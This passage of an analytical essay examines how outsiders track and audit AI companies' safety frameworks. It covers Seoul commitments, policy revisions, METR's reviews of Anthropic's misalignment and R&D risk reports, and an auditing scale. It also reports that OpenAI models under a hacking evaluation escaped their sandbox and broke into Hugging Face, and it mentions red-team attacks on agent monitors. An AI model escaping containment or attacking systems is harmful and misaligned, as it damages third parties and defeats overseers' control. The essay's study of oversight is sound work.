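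A poor rating can also hide a disagreement about method. The Brennan Center (2025) noted that Adobe lacked tools for detecting AI-generated content, but also recorded the company's view that such tools do not yet work well and that labelling content at its source is better. The accord did ask for detection, so Adobe fell short, but disagreeing about the method is different from neglecting the commitment.

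### Who kept the Seoul promise

The promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 French summit is much easier to check. METR's December 2025 list is the most recent complete one.

| Status | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
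| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework, as had two of the four that joined later. GovAI still counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2026, and the Future of Life Institute graded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as a company without one that summer. No other signatory appears to have published a framework by early December 2026, although a smaller one could have done so unnoticed. A company might also have given a framework to the EU's AI Office under the Code of Practice, which would help it comply with European law but would not fulfil a promise to publish.

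xAI met the deadline only with a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. It published the fuller version in August 2025, six months after the date it had set itself. A tracker with a single yes-or-no column would now show xAI as having kept its promise, so it needs another column for the date.

The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out their frameworks, which is harder to record. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as "substantially implemented" and OpenAI's as in progress. It wrote that the extent of implementation was not clear for Google DeepMind and Meta. It based the ratings for Anthropic and xAI on the companies' own survey answers. A company that describes its unfinished work frankly will look worse than one that doesn't, so the ratings are not good evidence that xAI was further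 ahead than OpenAI.

### Following each release

Many of the promises in a company's safety framework apply each time it releases a model. To track these, a reviewer lists what a release should trigger, such as a new evaluation or a model card, and checks for it on the day of release.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed such a check in the spring of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model was available without a model card. A week earlier, Google had told the magazine that it had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, puts the delay at almost a month in its *Open Letter Background Information*. It sensibly treats the delay as a violation of the "spirit" of the Seoul commitments, and uses the word "explicitly" only for Google's failure to say whether governments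 had taken part in the testing, even when reporters asked.

The Midas Project publishes cases of this kind on a website called Watchtower. One concerns Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini 3 puts more effort into a hard problem. Google updated the mode on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published one.

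A spokesperson said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro and that the model's existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher thinks the timing suggests that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. If so, the public had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

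Google's own documents give some support to its first answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as "an optional setting" of that model, so an evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro could reasonably have covered it. The update also improved Deep Think by less than the jump from 31.1 to 84.6 percent suggests, because those scores compare the new Deep Think with the ordinary model, not the previous Deep Think.

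Two other model cards count against Google. The company had published a separate card for an earlier version of the mode, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), so it had not always thought the underlying model's card was enough. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, the company justified relying on Gemini 3 Pro's safety results by explaining that Flash was less capable, an argument that cannot be used for an update that makes a model more capable.

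None of this establishes a breach, because the sentence the Midas Project quoted is a promise to evaluate, and Google says that it did. But Google did not say when it ran the additional evaluations, what they covered or which model it tested, and any of these details would have helped settle the dispute. Google revised its framework that April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, says the revised framework is clearer about when and how Google reassesses new versions of a model. It also notes that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, has not written a separate document for regulators. A future dispute over the same promise would therefore probably concern a text that California can enforce.

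### Following each revision

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. To catch this, a tracker needs every version of a framework, with dates.

Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft safety policy of February 2025 with the version of that August. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. In the August version, it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications, and that it "may notify" law enforcement in those cases. xAI did not publish a list of the changes or give reasons for them.

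The February document was a draft that xAI may never have put into practice, so the comparison needs some care. The changes also went in both directions, since the August version added a numerical limit on how often a model may lie. Stelling and colleagues point out that a change of wording may not reflect any change inside the company. Their study followed revisions only at xAI and Google DeepMind, because those two companies happened to update their frameworks during the study. They also found an older deletion at OpenAI, where the first version of the Preparedness Framework had set up a dedicated workstream for finding new kinds of risk. None of the twelve frameworks they scored contained more than a brief mention of that task.

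Anthropic, by contrast, explained its largest revision at length. It had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations alone. Its main argument was that if one careful company paused, careless ones would set the pace of development.

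In the accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic rejected the option of defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, because it considered this contrary to the policy's intent.

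An appendix to version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. "Highly capable" roughly means able to fully automate the work of a large, top-tier research team or dramatically accelerate it. Anthropic judges for itself whether either situation has arisen, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

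Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". The timing gives this some support, because Anthropic withdrew the promise just as keeping it was becoming likely to be inconvenient. Anthropic itself wrote that some of its models had "clearly approached" the old thresholds.

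GovAI's analysts first viewed the change to Anthropic's policy negatively but came to view it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and a footnote in the old policy would have let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. They think openly dropping the promise to pause was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the footnote. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. However, they think it could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They also see a loss in the change, because breaking a promise to pause attracts a kind of scrutiny that publishing a worrying risk report does not.

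A tracker that began in February 2026 would miss the footnote's earlier history. The first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Far fewer people noticed this weakening of the promise to pause than noticed its removal sixteen months later.

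Anthropic made another small revision on 14 May 2025, narrowing its next security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. The company put that standard into effect for the first time the same month. Its reason for the change was that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. That reason may well be sound, but a tracker should still record that the requirement became easier just before Anthropic had to meet it.

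### Missed, disputed or rewritten

Gallagher sorts the Midas Project's cases into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. Evading covers Deep Think and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and ignoring covers a model that xAI released despite its limit on lying. "Evading" and "ignoring" describe motives, which outsiders can rarely see, so the labels below depend only on the policy text and the public facts.

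| Entry | When it applies | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The wording is clear and nobody contests the facts | Mistral AI had published no framework ten months after the French summit | Publication would change it to "kept late" |
| Disputed | The company contests the facts or what the promise means | Google's update to Deep Think | Dated evaluations of the model that Google released |
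| Rewritten | The company changed the promise before anyone showed a breach | Anthropic's promise to pause | Evidence that a model had already met the old condition for a pause |

A tracker should not treat a rewritten promise as a kept one. In Anthropic's case "missed" would also be wrong, because nobody has shown that the company passed a point at which its old policy required a pause and carried on regardless. But people had relied on the promise, and some of them understood it to rule out what Anthropic then did. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quotes an earlier account of such policies, according to which companies would delay their models "if needed". The participant concedes that this doesn't explicitly say a company would pause alone, but finds it odd to read in an exception for when rivals carry on. An entry for a rewritten promise should therefore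 give the old wording, the new wording, the company's reasons and the time between the change and the next release that the old wording would have affected.

A tracker can need two entries for one event. Anthropic's removal of the pause is a rewritten promise in a record of its own policy and a disputed one in a record of the Seoul commitments, which it had also signed. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, companies that signed those commitments agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic was free to rewrite its own policy, but doing so did not change the Seoul agreement. It could answer that the agreement lets each company set its own thresholds and change its approach if it explains the change in public, as Anthropic did.

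### Which cases enter the record

The Midas Project says on its home page that when it finds evidence of backtracking or inadequate controls, it documents the gap and publicly presses the company to correct it. This is a reasonable way to campaign, and its account of Deep Think includes both of Google's replies. But a list that starts from suspected failures cannot show how often companies keep their promises. Google published model cards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Watchtower cites the Gemini 3.1 Pro card as evidence against the company.

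Counting violations also favours companies that promise little. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. If it still has no safety framework, a tracker can give it only one entry about frameworks, for failing to publish one. Anthropic has issued nine versions of a long policy, so trackers have something new to check every few months. On a simple count of broken or weakened promises, Mistral could easily look more reliable than Anthropic.

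A tracker can address this by deciding what to record before it knows the outcome. METR already does part of this for revisions by archiving every version of Anthropic's policy, including the four that followed version 3.0 between April and July 2026 and drew less attention. For releases, a tracker would list every model a company launches and every promise each launch triggers, then record whether the company kept each promise. Wang and colleagues achieved similar coverage by answering all 480 questions, whether or not anyone had complained. But neither they nor any small organisation could investigate every answer as closely as the Midas Project investigated Deep Think. A tracker with limited staff could draw a random sample from the full list each quarter, ask every company in the sample the same questions, and publish the replies next to its own verdicts.

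## Audits by outsiders with access to internal evidence

Google told the Midas Project that it had run extra safety evaluations on Deep Think. The Midas Project could not check this, because Google had not published the results. An auditor with access to the company could ask for the files, look at the dates and see which model Google had tested.

An auditor's conclusions depend on the type of audit. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedure. In an evidence review, the auditor judges whether the company's tests and arguments support its conclusion. In a risk assessment, the auditor estimates how much danger remains and whether it is acceptable. Suppose a company promises to test every model for the ability to help build a biological weapon, and runs the test on schedule, but the test is too crude to detect the ability. The company would pass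 a compliance audit, but an auditor reviewing the evidence would find it poor, and the size of the risk would still be unknown.

### How each kind of audit works

In a compliance audit, the auditor picks a period, finds the version of the framework then in force and lists every commitment that events in the period triggered. Keeping each commitment should have left a record, such as a dated test report or the minutes of a meeting. The auditor asks for these records and also interviews the staff involved, because someone could have written a record after the fact. The auditor then marks each commitment as kept, broken or impossible to determine.

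An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have settled part of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that proxy tests and its own experts had found no long-range autonomy, and the auditor could have checked whether anyone recorded those findings before the release. But the records would not have shown what the disputed clause meant, so a compliance audit still needs a close reading of the policy first.

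An evidence reviewer starts from the company's conclusion and works backwards through the claims that support it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) suits this approach because it presents the company's case on misalignment as eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment the company already knows about. A reviewer who accepts the first claim but doubts the second can check how much of the conclusion still holds.

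A full risk assessment also requires a risk tolerance, and none of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored expressed one fully in numbers. Outside reviewers therefore tend to describe the remaining risk as "low" or "very low", and readers have to decide whether that is low enough.

### What companies have agreed to

Companies have promised different kinds of outside review. In the policy it replaced in February 2026, Anthropic limited its outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could have reported that the company skipped a required test, but not that a test was useless. G42 promised annual external audits, which helped it place third in SaferAI's scores. OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's capabilities only when it deems this warranted. Illinois will require audits of whether developers comply with their own policies, starting in 2028.

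Anthropic has since moved towards outside review of its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has authority over most board seats, may request such a review. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic arranged reviews by METR without such a request.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader promise that covers compliance as well as risk. He committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they could check whether it was following its own safety practices and keeping its promises, disclose any incidents, and help judge how well aligned its models are and how it trains them.

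The published results are narrower. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It also lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. One was at Anthropic, and the other, with a researcher from Redwood Research, was at OpenAI. Both found new vulnerabilities. All of this work concerns evidence, safeguards or risk, and no company appears to have published an outside audit of whether it followed its framework. G42 published its framework by February 2025, so at least one annual audit should have taken place by now, but the company may have kept the results private.

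### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argued that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR's reviewers worked from a single document, Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge the argument and see what Anthropic had left out of the public version, but they could not compare the internal version with the company's underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor edits after hearing from the company and changed none of its conclusions.

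Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A company can maintain its safeguards as its models improve, but it is working to remove the limits on their capabilities. The conclusion therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and might not hold for the next one, even if Anthropic changed nothing else.

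They were much more critical of the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This matters because a reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if the method would have given the same result when the risk was high.

Some examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing how monitoring failed may help someone defeat it, but the removal made the safeguards look better than they were. The public knows this only because METR had seen the internal version and Anthropic, which could have cut METR's remark about the examples, left it in.

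In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict on Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

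A single grade would have hidden this. Averaging "poor evidence" with "very low risk" gives something like "satisfactory", which describes neither finding.

### More access, more redaction

METR's work with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 took place under several sets of terms.

| Published | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September: capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
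| 20 October: misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact | No redactions |
| 5 November: how far AI is speeding up research | The private risk report, scores of unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

The review with the most evidence had much of it redacted, while the review with the least had no redactions. This is expected, since an evaluator who sees more confidential information has more to leave out. A lack of redactions therefore doesn't by itself show that an audit was thorough.

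In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what careful wording can conceal. In the public risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company had been.

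In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A compliance auditor often needs to know first whether a model has crossed a threshold, and here two groups with access to much of the same private evidence could not settle that question.

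Anthropic defends the redactions as protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason for a company that worries about the pace of AI development, but it also suits Anthropic commercially. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

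Redaction sometimes removes less. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no information redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort and lets readers know how much of the argument they are missing, though it doesn't restore the evidence.

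The terms have also improved. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's team now has access similar to employees' and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported that the company no longer has a veto over publication.

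### Levels of assurance

"Audited by a third party" could mean that an auditor read one document or spent three months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale for distinguishing such audits. The paper comes from a large group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank co-founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute's aim as making outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal".

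The group defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Under this definition, the auditor has to examine released products as well as the models a company uses internally, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. Trackers and scorecards have the least evidence about these last three areas.

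The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. Level 1 resembles the outside testing that companies already arrange, with limited access and a good deal of trust in what the company provides. When AVERI launched in January, Fortune (2026) reported that level 4 would be strong enough to support international agreements on AI. An auditor at that level would have to be able to catch a company or country trying to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

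METR's October review would rank near the bottom of this scale because the reviewers relied on Anthropic's own account of the facts. The team now working inside the company should be able to reach a higher level if it can choose what to look at. In the November assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR received more access than it had expected.

The levels measure how confident an auditor can be in a finding, not how safe the company is. A level 4 audit could show, almost beyond doubt, that a company had followed its policy even if that policy was weak.

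### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically, as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

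The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on the dates with the administration's AI task force in December. The last column of the table applies the tests from earlier sections.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | No stated size or powers |
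| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No date for finishing the audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | An announcement is enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards are internal to each company |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | "Aim to" makes this a goal |

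The pledge to hire an auditor is a commitment, because anyone could recognise a breach if a company announced no auditor and could not name one when asked. The accord's pledges are voluntary, so this one is not a binding provision. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The timetable does not specify which standard the auditors should apply. They could use each company's safety framework, the requirements of California or the European Union, or the minimum internal standards the accord calls for. The internal standards may not exist when the auditors start, because companies have until a month after the hiring deadline to put them in place. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and then write the standards it will be audited against.

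The auditor's job is also loosely defined. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An evaluator who measures what a model can do would satisfy that wording without checking whether the company kept its promises. Anthropic already works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR, so it may well consider the pledge met. Anyone recording the result in January should note each auditor's name, the question the auditor has to answer, the standard, and whether the auditor may publish.

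### Who pays and who chooses

Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR were held to the rules for accountants, it would probably have to recuse itself. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted.

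The complaint about money is the easiest to answer. METR was not paid for its September assessment, and in its August funding update it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it does not need a fee from Anthropic. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR also criticised the company publicly in May and October.

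The complaint about access is harder to answer, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to come back. In the reviews of May, October and November, METR faulted the evidence or its interpretation but each time agreed that the risk was low. The risk may well have been low, but the pattern would look the same if evaluators felt free to criticise methods but were reluctant to dispute the conclusion that matters most to the company. A better test of METR's independence will come when it believes a model is dangerous and the company wants to release it.

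Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Both have inside access, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, and they report to an authority that can give the bank orders.

Financial audit is a closer parallel, because listed companies also pay their auditors, and a committee of the company's own board usually chooses them. This arrangement is tolerable because outsiders write the accounting standards, the law restricts an auditor's personal and financial ties to the client, and investors can sue. Even so, the system failed badly at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to set auditing standards and inspect auditors.

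AI auditing has few of these supports. In a critique of the White House accord, Avani Desai, the chief executive of an assurance firm, asks who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if the government required accreditation, but the gap is real, because the accord's timetable lets a company hire anyone as its auditor.

Financial auditing also suggests a way to deal with redaction. The public never sees most of an auditor's working papers, but readers can rely on the short published opinion partly because the auditor applied public rules and an inspector can later demand the papers. A government body or a second evaluator with the right to read METR's unredacted assessment could check it in the same way, without revealing Anthropic's research methods to its rivals.

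### Passing an easy test

A compliance auditor can hold a company only to what it has written, so a company can do well by writing little. Gallagher made this point about Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode has added that the framework contains no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally, a criticism recounted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor checking compliance with it would have nothing to enforce on internal use, which is where Anthropic itself expects much of the danger from misalignment to arise. (One of the claims in its August report is that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with internal use.)

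One response is to let auditors assess more than compliance with the policy. METR could call Anthropic's evidence inadequate because it was judging an argument rather than checking a list of promises. The drawback is that the reviewer's judgement replaces a standard. Another competent team might have found the same report adequate, and a company that received a bad review could reasonably ask which rule it had broken.

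The other reply is to fix the policy. Under ARI (2026), a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, each developer's published framework would have to meet minimum federal standards that define what is adequate, and independent assessors would then verify compliance. Financial auditing works similarly, in that a company keeps its own books but does not decide what counts as profit. Common standards would also make a compliance audit much more informative, because passing would mean the same thing at every company.

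Standards for some risks would be hard to write because experts do not yet agree on how to measure them. METR and Anthropic could not establish whether AI had doubled the speed of research at a single company, even with the company's internal data, so a standard that depended on measuring that speedup would be hard to apply. Other standards would be easier to write, and a regulator could already require companies to test models before using them internally, keep dated records and let auditors publish their findings without a company veto.

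Until such rules exist, an auditor can make it harder for a company to get credit for complying with a weak policy by reporting how much of the policy could be checked. If a framework contains forty statements about safeguards and only six are definite enough to test, reporting that the company complied with those six is much more honest than calling it "fully compliant".

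## What incidents and results reveal about a framework

A company can pass a compliance audit of a weak policy and still have an accident. In an outcome audit, the auditor starts with an incident, or a long period without one, and works back to the policy, asking which clauses applied, whether the company followed them, and whether following them would have changed the result. Any answer about what would have changed is partly a guess, because nobody can rerun events under a better policy.

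### Compliance and harm

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Framework followed | The framework may have worked, or the danger may never have arisen | The framework had a gap, or the company had accepted some risk |
| Framework not followed | The company was lucky, something else protected it, or the rule was unnecessary | The company failed to carry out its policy, but the policy might not have helped anyway |

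Suppose a framework requires a second engineer to approve every test of a dangerous model. If the company skips the approval and no harm follows, the approval may never have been worth the time. If the company skips it and a model escapes through a flaw that no engineer would have spotted, the breach did not cause the harm, and enforcing the rule more strictly would not prevent a repeat.

Harm counts directly against a framework's text only if the company fully complied with it, and even then a single event is limited evidence. A policy that cuts a company's yearly chance of an accident from 10 percent to 1 percent is very good, yet about one in a hundred companies that follow it will still have an accident each year.

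The auditor also needs to decide in advance what counts as harm. The incident described next fell far short of what OpenAI's framework calls severe harm, but the company affected would still consider it harmful.

### Which commitments covered the test

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with what the public knows about the test.

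| What the framework calls for | Did it cover this test? | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a version of the model that almost never refuses | Yes | OpenAI did this |
| For High models, isolating workloads and monitoring security logs around the clock | Probably | OpenAI had isolation and alerts, but the isolation failed |
| For High cyber models in large-scale internal deployment, safeguards against misalignment | Doubtful, since a test may not be a deployment | OpenAI did not monitor the reasoning of models in every run that used tools |
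| For Critical models, safeguards during development | Only if OpenAI had found or forecast a Critical level | OpenAI first raised that possibility in August, about Astra |
| Reviewing safeguards when there is evidence that they are not working | Arguably | OpenAI made repairs after an alert, but models escaped within days |

In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had reduced the models' refusals and run the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The framework calls for tests of this kind because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. Harm occurred even though OpenAI followed that clause of its policy.

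The security clause is harder to judge. It applies to models rated High, and OpenAI had treated the older GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, so the clause probably covered the models in this test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After another alert, on 5 July, responders found that agents had compromised a service in the research environment. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Models reached the internet the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

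These alerts look like obvious warnings now, and OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit in November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. An auditor would want to know how many similar alerts OpenAI received that spring and how many were false alarms. If there were hundreds of false alarms, letting the run continue on 27 June may have been reasonable. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then the staff knew what the agents had done to the company's own systems.

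Using documents that predate an event helps reduce hindsight bias. OpenAI warned in its April 2025 framework about models that could get past sandboxes and monitoring, so it can't say that nobody had thought of an escape. But it tied the strictness of its controls mainly to a model's rating, which comes partly from tests like this one. A new model may therefore undergo its most dangerous test before anyone knows how strong the controls should be. OpenAI partly addresses this by promising to "start to work on safeguards" when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but the framework doesn't require it to finish that work before the test.

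The framework also sets out who approves a release but not who can stop a test. That omission matters because, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' behaviour in early July.

### Who disclosed the incident

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own.

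Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Department of Justice says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The technical report partly supports both versions. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about activity in its own research systems, and staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day, after the two companies compared evidence. The monitoring therefore partly worked, but it did not reveal the attack on another company while it was happening.

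OpenAI deserves some credit for the disclosure, because it promises in its framework to publish information about major deployments, not about accidents in testing. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and was investigating it, so it would have been hard for OpenAI to stay silent.

California's SB 53 did not require a report of the incident. The state considered it below the law's threshold, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even reportable incidents do not have to be made public. The incident also fell outside the law's enforcement rules, which set no penalty for an accident alone, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

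Congress may repeat the exclusion for testing. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill was drafted before the incident was disclosed, which probably explains the mismatch.

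### What the attorneys general demanded

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive. The letter, published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), made three demands:

- preserve all records that might be relevant, including those on earlier intrusions and on policies for safe testing
- protect staff who report unlawful or harmful activities
- stop evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks, until OpenAI shows that it can control them

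The request for records would help an auditor most, because it covers internal concerns about model testing as well as the incident itself. Meeting the demand to stop testing could leave OpenAI less sure of what its models can do if the halt is long, because its framework relies on such evaluations to establish whether a model has reached High or Critical. OpenAI had already blocked the evaluation involved, on 20 July.

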